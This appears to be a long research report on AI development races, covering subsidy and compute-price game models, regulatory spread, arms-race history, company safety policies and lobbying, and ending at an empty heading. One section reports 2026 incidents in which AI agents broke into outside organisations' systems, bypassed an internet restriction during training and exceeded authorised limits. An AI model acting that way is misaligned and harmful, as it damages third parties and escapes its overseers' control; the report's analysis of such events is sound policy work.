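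Suppose two companies, one from country A and one from country B, sell the same product to buyers in a third country. The price is *P* = *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs *c* to make. Let *a* − *c* be 12. Each company chooses how much to produce based on how much it expects the other to produce. If B's company makes *q* units, A's company earns the most by making (12 − *q*)/2. B's company reasons the same way, so each company makes 4 units and earns 4 per unit, for a profit of 16.

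Now A's government pays its company 3 per unit. The company's best output rises to (15 − *q*)/2, and B's company cuts back in response. In the new equilibrium, A's company makes 6 units and B's makes 3. Each unit sells for 3 more than it costs to make, so A's company earns 18 from sales and 18 from the subsidy, for a profit of 36. Subtracting the subsidy leaves country A with 18, two more than before, while B's company earns only 9.

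Without the subsidy, A's company could not credibly threaten to make 6 units, because if B's company still made 3, A's would earn more by cutting its own output to 4.5. The subsidy makes 6 units the company's best choice. A subsidy of 3 is also the best A can offer, because with a subsidy of *s*, A nets (4 + 2*s*/3)(4 − *s*/3), which is highest when *s* = 3.

B's government can do the same. If it pays *t* per unit, A's best subsidy is (12 − *t*)/4, and the same formula gives B's best subsidy with the countries reversed. Each subsidy is the best response to the other when both governments pay 2.4 per unit. Each company then makes 4.8 units and sells them for 2.4 above cost, so each country nets 11.52.

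| Subsidies | A nets | B nets | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| A pays 3 | 18 | 9 | 40.5 |
| Both pay 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 |

Countries A and B would both be better off without subsidies, but neither wants to stop alone, because A would net only 10.24 if it stopped while B continued. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the hasty companies faced, but the countries are racing for market share and nobody takes a safety risk. The buyers' gain, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay, is larger than the two countries' combined loss. So a contest of AI subsidies would be evidence that governments compete, but not that they are giving up safety.

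The model depends on details that governments rarely know. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if companies compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy can be an export tax. New companies may also enter and compete away the profit that the subsidy was meant to capture. In 1988, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated the market for an early memory chip and concluded that Japan's protected home market had been essential to its companies' success abroad but had cost Japan more than it gained.

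### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) brought subsidies into the safety race by adding the price of compute, the processing power developers need. Each company in the model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster lowers everyone's payoff.

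Performance and safety depend on compute as follows:

*performance* = *B* × (performance compute)^β

*safety* = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ (*performance*)^θ

Safety here means the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster, so odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) describe how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe, and it can be negative if better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a possible case of low or negative θ, since customers are unlikely to buy a car unless it both performs well and drives safely.

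For identical companies, a higher compute price makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a company whose odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1 doubles both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, and the probability of avoiding disaster drops from 80% to 74%. If θ is 0, the odds rise to about 5.7 to 1, and the probability rises to 85%. Cheaper compute therefore makes disaster more likely when the extra capability adds more risk than the extra safety research removes, and less likely when it adds less.

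Unless θ is low, a small discount for one company makes disaster more likely, for the same reason that cheap compute for everyone does. A very large discount makes disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured company can afford to spend on safety. This result assumes that companies care about performance only as a way to win, and it no longer holds if they also want powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

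Jensen and colleagues also asked which company a government should help when it can afford only a moderate discount. In their example, one company is twice as productive as the other and the discount halves the price of compute. When θ is moderately high, helping the more productive company is better, because a larger lead lets it relax. When θ is very high, helping neither is safest. When θ is low and each company can cause a disaster, helping the weaker company is better than helping the stronger one, because a company that falls far behind cuts corners on safety.

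Whether it is safer to help the more cautious company depends on why it is cautious. If it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it should get the discount. If their views on the difficulty differ only slightly, the discount may do harm. If the company is cautious because it expects a disaster to be worse, helping its less worried rival is often safer. The rival will feel less pressure to sacrifice safety once it has a lead, and the worried company will not give up much safety to keep pace.

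These results come from numerical calculations over many parameter values, not proofs. The more important limitation is that the person setting the price wants only safety and knows everything about the companies. A developmental state would also want growth, and a legislator might want a factory in the right district. In practice, a discount large enough to make competitors irrelevant would create a protected monopoly with an incentive to claim that it was the safest choice. Jensen and colleagues propose further work on contracts that give companies discounted compute in return for a promised level of safety. That would resemble South Korea's bargain with its exporters, with safety targets in place of export targets.

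### When strict rules spread

Governments also compete through the rules they set. Askell and colleagues thought that countries might attract AI companies by regulating them lightly, and there is evidence of such competition in other areas of policy. The legal scholar William Cary argued in 1974 that American states, led by Delaware, had weakened their company law to attract incorporations. Average corporate tax rates in rich countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in 2018, as governments tried to keep companies and profits from moving abroad.

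In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel found that strict rules can also spread. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers could not ignore such a large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's and let California go further. Vogel called this the California effect. It requires a large, rich market with strict rules, and companies that gain from selling one product everywhere.

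Anu Bradford extended the argument to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article that she developed into a book in 2020. The EU can influence companies worldwide if its market is large, its officials can enforce strict rules, the activity it regulates cannot easily move, and companies find it impractical to follow European rules only in Europe. A company that sells to customers in Europe cannot avoid the rules by relocating, the way a bank can avoid a tax by moving its headquarters.

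For AI, this suggests that rules attached to sales in a large market will spread more easily than rules attached to the place where a company trains a model. The effect could also fail, because a company may be able to switch off a feature for European users or delay a release there for far less money than a carmaker would spend designing a second car. Strict rules would then stay local even if no government had lowered its standards. We should therefore expect pressure in both directions, and a single country weakening or strengthening its AI rules would be little evidence for either theory.

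### Arms races with causes at home

Race theorists could also have drawn on a long debate among scholars of the nuclear arms race. In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, explained the build-up as action and reaction, with each side building weapons because it saw, or feared, what the other was building. If he was right, knowledge of the rival's forces should explain a large part of a country's decisions about its own.

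Graham Allison and Frederic Morris found that explanation inadequate in *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975). They gave much more weight to domestic causes, such as rivalry between the armed services, the interests of weapons laboratories, and bargains among officials and legislators. A laboratory with a promising design wants to continue its work, and a service whose main weapon is a bomber has reasons to want another. The Soviet threat made such requests easier to defend but did not determine their content.

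The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s is the obvious example. The Air Force, which expected to operate many of the new American missiles, estimated a larger Soviet force than did the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By late 1961 officials knew that the United States was well ahead, yet the government settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces this number largely to domestic bargaining, in which the Air Force had asked for many more.

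Albert Wohlstetter questioned the idea of an arms race in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared official American forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built, and found that after the early 1960s the forecasts were usually too low. American spending on strategic weapons had also fallen. His evidence counts against a simple spiral of action and reaction. It is also a reason not to assume that officials always exaggerate a threat when they could gain from doing so.

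In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie showed that engineers at Charles Stark Draper's laboratory in Massachusetts had to persuade the American armed services that more accurate missiles were possible and worth buying. Technical progress and Soviet pressure alone did not make missiles more accurate. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, while the Navy had less need for accuracy because its first submarine missiles only had to hit cities. With other institutions, the United States could have built different weapons under the same foreign threat.

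This work gives reason to look at who says that a rival is ahead in AI. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, calls declarations of an arms race mostly political rhetoric, which people use to demand money, criticise those in office or call for measures against a perceived danger. He adds that AI is harder to count than battleships, so selective statistics can support almost any story. The AI Now Institute claims that American companies have used talk of a race with China to oppose proposed regulation since the mid-2010s. It made this claim after the events, but Allison and Morris had given good reasons decades earlier to expect such behaviour. A company's warning about a rival can still be true even if the company profits from it.

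### What each theory expects of governments

The early race models leave out trade and subsidies, so a fair comparison needs a broader account of rivalry between states. Joanne Gowa provided one in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes both countries richer, and a hostile country can spend its gains on military power, so governments have a reason to trade less with adversaries. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe expected security to shape or dominate economic considerations, which supports a similar prediction for AI.

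Industrial policy can also lead a government to withhold technology. Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete's 1997 book lists strong efforts to delay competitors from catching up as one feature of Britain's innovation system in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, while its merchants sold cloth around the world. The AI equivalent would be to sell chips to a rival but not the machines that make them. A government mainly worried about a race would withhold the chips too, since they help the rival build better AI immediately.

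To win a race, the country that is behind should buy the best foreign chips it can get. But if it wants an industry of its own, it may follow List and refuse them so that domestic companies have customers, even if this slows it down. Fear of sabotage or a sudden embargo could also explain a refusal. We can partly separate the motives by checking whether the government restricts similar goods from friendly countries, and whether it relaxes the restriction when domestic companies can't meet demand.

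The table lists these and other predictions. Most extrapolate from older industries to AI, and the race-rivalry entries for company support and diffusion are inferences from Dafoe's emphasis on security.

| Question | Industrial policy and domestic interests | Security race between states | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may companies sell to the rival? | Finished products, but not the machines for making them | Neither, if the products strengthen the rival's AI | Freeman and Soete, 1997; Gowa, 1994 |
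| Does a country that is behind buy the rival's better products? | It restricts them to give domestic companies customers | It buys all it can, unless it fears sabotage or an embargo | List, 1841; Johnson, 1982; Dafoe, 2018 |
| Which companies receive support? | In a developmental state, those that meet targets; in the public-choice view, those with political influence | The most capable developers, whatever their connections | Amsden, 1989; Cohen and Noll, 1991; Dafoe, 2018 |
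| Do governments pay for diffusion? | Yes, especially where they already have programmes that help ordinary companies adopt technology | Very little, because most money goes to the frontier and military uses | *Does Technology Policy Matter?*, 1987; OECD, 1997; Dafoe, 2018 |
| What happens when evidence contradicts a claim that the rival is ahead? | People who benefit from the claim repeat it, and spending continues | Officials correct the claim, and spending slows | Allison and Morris, 1975; McNamara, 1967 |
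| What happens when a large market adopts strict product rules? | Companies apply them elsewhere, and other governments copy them | Other governments keep their rules light to avoid losing speed or companies | Vogel, 1995; Bradford, 2012; Askell and colleagues, 2019 |

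## Did companies trade safety for speed?

The race models' clearest prediction is that a leading developer takes fewer precautions when a rival catches up. AI companies rarely publish how long they test a model before release, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and their unnamed sources. But there are enough reports about Google and OpenAI to compare each company with itself a few years earlier.

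### Shorter tests and late reports

Google had capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it kept them from the public, partly because they could give false and offensive answers. In January 2023, the *New York Times* article *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* reported that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take and speed up its reviews. Two months later, Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), some employees who had tested Bard asked the company not to launch it. Google became less careful once it had a serious rival, much as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

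OpenAI spent less time testing as its lead shrank. It reported spending six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2024 it announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the *Washington Post* later reported that the safety team had about a week to test it. The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers of o3 had less than a week, and its sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that safety reviews have become much shorter since GPT-4.

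OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is partly plausible, since GPT-4o was a smaller step than GPT-4 and a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A team with a week would have missed anything that took that long to find.

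Companies have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their risks. Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published the model card, a report on a model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Waiting for the report would have delayed the release by those three weeks. xAI, which was trying to catch up with the leaders, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August.

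At least one company strengthened its precautions despite having close rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards to stop its Claude Opus 4 model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, before it had established that the model needed them. But models had also become more capable, so a company could add safeguards and still run a higher risk of disaster than before. The reports support the prediction about testing time fairly well for two companies, but they are not enough to show whether overall safety fell.

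### A race in the laboratory

They also cannot show what Google and OpenAI would have done without rivals. An experimenter can at least control the rules of the race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company racing against one other company.

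In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

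Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, and the data did not support them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Among players who had just made a safe move and were level with their opponent, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%.

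The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only if the analysis accounted for players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to keep playing unsafe. The experiment is therefore better evidence for imitation than for fear of falling behind.

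The experiment also left out the main danger in the race models, because a setback hurt only the player who caused it. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the researchers could not compare races with and without pressure from a rival. The participants, who played online for small payments, had no safety team, shareholders or regulator to answer to.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, with 60 records of play for each. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when it was instructed to adopt a personality at the top of the risk scale, the pattern reversed, with 63% of its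 moves unsafe when leading and 50% when last.

These results are hard to interpret because a language model can give a valid answer without following the game. In a separate check on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the names of the moves could also change how it played. The study is a useful warning to anyone who wants to simulate AI companies with language models, but it provides very little evidence about the companies themselves.

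### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' own policies are better evidence of how they think about competitors. OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took its current form in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". This is the logic of a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism.

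But OpenAI attached conditions that a company in Armstrong and colleagues' model would have no reason to accept. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI ever makes an adjustment, since it has to announce it. They will find it much harder to judge whether the adjustment adds meaningful risk, which OpenAI assesses for itself.

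Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

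Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the race literature. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was not responding to a particular rival that had abandoned its safeguards, though a race to the bottom can start without such a rival.

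Anthropic still promises to try to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This resembles the cautious strategy in Han and colleagues' model, which copies the opponent's behaviour and works poorly in a short race. The company also added regular public reports on the risks of its models. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still included the explanation for not acting alone.

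Companies weaken their promises when the threat of law fades, according to self-regulation research, or because of rivals, according to the race models. Anthropic gave both reasons, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. However, the threat of regulation had not simply faded. GovAI points out that company policies like Anthropic's had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. On balance the change fits the race models better, though a company that wanted more freedom for commercial reasons would have good reason to give the same explanation.

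Regulation can limit how far companies loosen their safety standards in response to rivals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI uses it alongside its voluntary policy. If a rival lowers its standards, OpenAI can adjust the voluntary policy, but it still has to comply with European law.

### How well companies kept their promises

Starting in 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of these companies against detailed criteria based on the commitments, giving points for what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers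 that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that had excellent security but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures disclosure better than conduct. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* was broader, with outside experts grading the safety practices of seven companies. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it is not neutral about how high the standards should be.

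King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care would have led us to expect uneven compliance, and so would race researchers, so the result does not favour either approach. The studies of AI companies, unlike King and Lenox's, do not compare companies that made promises with companies that did not, so the scores cannot show whether the promises changed anything.

### Why companies held back in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers slowed down on purpose. The first pauses followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest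 models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet restriction during training and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

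Anthropic had a similar experience. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The incidents are the best explanation for these decisions, because each decision followed a specific failure and affected the kind of work that had failed. Liability may have contributed, since breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits and the victims are easy to identify. If the Associated Press is right about the cause of OpenAI's September pause, government pressure is a more plausible explanation for that pause than for Anthropic's. Fear of a shared disaster explains the pauses less well, because a company gains only limited protection by stopping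 its own work when any developer could cause the disaster.

The pauses are evidence against the claim that competitive pressure always wins, but weaker evidence against the game-theoretic models. In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose safety when the risk of a setback is high enough, and the incidents gave companies reason to think that risk was higher than they had believed. Companies also had a commercial reason to pause, since an AI model that exceeds its authority is a bad product. The training pause in August lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Shelving Astra's successor was probably a bigger sacrifice, because customers could buy from rivals in the meantime.

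The calls to slow the whole industry are different because they mention a shared danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, but it committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The companies were asking for a rule that would bind their competitors, as race researchers would expect. Critics suspected government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their rents.

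### When can rivals slow down together?

Fudenberg and Koh asked whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government. Each company in their model chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable company is above the threshold, but not otherwise, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

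A company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for the case where both companies keep exactly level with the safety threshold.

Suppose both companies are pacing and consider racing instead. Each company's capability would then grow faster by 1 − *g*, and its profits by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its own progress raises its profits while its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard, or rate of disaster, is lower than (1 − *g*)(α − β), both companies prefer to race.

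Now suppose that both are racing and one considers slowing down alone. It would give up (1 − *g*)α, a larger amount, because its rival's progress would continue to hurt it. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher still. There are therefore three regions:

| Hazard | Equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Both companies earn more by racing, despite the danger |
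| Between the two values | Racing or pacing | Both prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down alone |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | A leading company gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.45, the companies race. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same hazard is high enough that pacing is the only outcome. Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive because the companies can grow almost as fast while staying safe. When the hazard changes as the companies move further above the threshold, the model uses an average, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

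In the middle region, as in the two-company game in which customers punish haste, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Anthropic's policy describes nearly the same situation, since the company would follow stricter standards if others did but will not do so alone. The incidents of 2026 may have convinced companies that the hazard was higher than they had thought, which would have moved them out of the region where only racing makes sense. Fudenberg and Koh published their model after Amodei's call, so this explanation is made in hindsight, and nobody can measure the hazard. A company that wanted to race while looking responsible could make the same statements.

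Agreement can come too late. If AI is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long and cost too much profit.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before a company can see its rival's progress. During the delay, a company that breaks the agreement can race unnoticed and build a lead. With the original numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing can last with a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. In the middle region, a lower hazard therefore requires much faster detection. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the delay.

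This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which information about rivals often makes a race more dangerous. But teams in that model choose a level of safety only once, so they can use what they know about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can also respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of that response discourages cheating.

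### The White House Accord and the speed of the race

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company is to set up: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

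The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that some of its steps might later become law. It does not require companies to publish audit results or limit how fast they develop AI. King and Lenox's findings give little reason to expect full compliance with such a programme. Outside audits are better than a promise alone only if somebody acts on the results.

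Gan argues that even full compliance would not slow the race. In his model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. He studies a period he calls takeoff, which begins with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

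The difference comes from what each laboratory counts as a reason to wait. A month of delay costs the laboratories as a group only the discount rate *r*, 0.25%, because one of them will win the commercial prize whenever they arrive. They should therefore accept the delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least that much. A laboratory that decides alone demands a much larger reduction:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

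*N* is the number of laboratories. The term *Nr* appears because each laboratory bears only one third of the hazard it adds. κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3%, or 33 times the group's figure.

The accord changes none of these numbers. Audits might lead laboratories to use more of their computing power for safety, but the model suggests that they would use part of the gain to go faster. If every laboratory raised the share it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, each would also raise the share it uses for capability from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Restraint by one laboratory would also do less than a common rule. If one almost stopped its capability research, its rivals would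 only cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

Gan calls his calibration illustrative, and none of these figures is a forecast. He took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set κ so that racing laboratories would choose the speed he had assumed. The 69 months are a result of the calculation, but they depend on the same assumptions and require laboratories to nearly stop capability research, spending just 0.06% of their computing power on it. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, takeoff would last 30 months and the risk would be 47%. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed race.

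Audits may also affect speed in a way the model leaves out. Laboratories in the model choose one research share for the whole period, and no auditor can make them wait. But a real company may delay a release if its auditor finds a serious fault, as OpenAI did after its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The fixed research share also explains why Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes could. Laboratories in Gan's model cannot respond when another breaks the pledge, but those in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Under the accord as signed, a company may learn from its own auditor how capable its unreleased models are, but nobody has to share this information with its rivals.

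## Did companies shape the rules in their own interest?

In September 2026 AI companies asked for rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. They had made similar requests before. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have written rules of this kind since 2023, so we can compare what companies said they wanted with how they responded to the texts. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, we must also show a plausible link between the industry's efforts and a harmful change in policy. Letters and amended bills seldom show why an official agreed to a company's request, though they often show what the company wanted.

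### A licence in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety rules. He added that he did not want to slow down small start-ups. His proposal, like other licensing proposals, fits both theories. Congress never created the agency, so there was no policy change that could count as capture.

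OpenAI later stopped pressing for the licence. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Axios (2025) described other leading AI companies as moving from begging for regulation to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. Neither theory explains this change well, because competition was fiercer in 2025 than in 2023, so a company that wanted protection from newcomers or from a race had more reason to ask for a licence. The simplest explanation is that a new administration disliked regulation and the companies asked for what they could get.

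In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules even before Altman's testimony. In September 2022, while European officials were drafting the AI Act, the company sent them a paper, which *Time* later published. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a draft that left out earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The draft gave foundation models (large models that others adapt for many purposes) a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so nobody can say whose request mattered most. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

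Later that year, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany took the lead in the argument. They feared that binding duties would leave Europe dependent on American models. In November, the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of Mistral's advisers, and researchers who study regulatory capture look for this kind of connection.

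The final Act is stricter on foundation models than the companies wanted, and stricter than the European Commission's first proposal in 2021, which contained no special duties for such models. Under the law that negotiators agreed in December 2023, all providers of general-purpose models have binding duties, and those with the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of most open models have lighter documentation duties. There is good evidence that companies influenced the June draft, but the final Act does not meet the standard for capture.

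### California's two bills

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, was the first American bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. Anthropic said it would support the bill only if it was amended. It wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm had happened. Legislators largely made both changes in August, and Wiener acknowledged that they had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

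OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

OpenAI's opposition fits capture theory better than the race models. The bill covered developers that did business in California, including all of OpenAI's main American rivals, so a company that wanted a rule binding everyone had good reason to support it. Elon Musk supported it although his company xAI was behind at the time, which counts against the prediction that trailing companies resist a safety rule most. But Musk had warned about AI for years and may not have been thinking about xAI's position.

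Anthropic clearly influenced the amendments, but whether the amendments harmed the public is disputed. Penalties that come only after a catastrophe are too late for its victims, but Anthropic argued that companies would find better precautions if the state did not prescribe them. The evidence that companies brought about the veto is weaker. Industry wanted it, but several members of Congress and some academics had also objected to the bill, and no document shows who persuaded Newsom.

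Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a narrower provision that may let a company report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state one.

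SB 53 was much closer than SB 1047 to what the industry could accept. But after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and they had recommended transparency requirements like those in SB 53. Their advice is a strong alternative explanation for the change, so this is not enough to show that the industry captured the process.

### New York rewrites its bill

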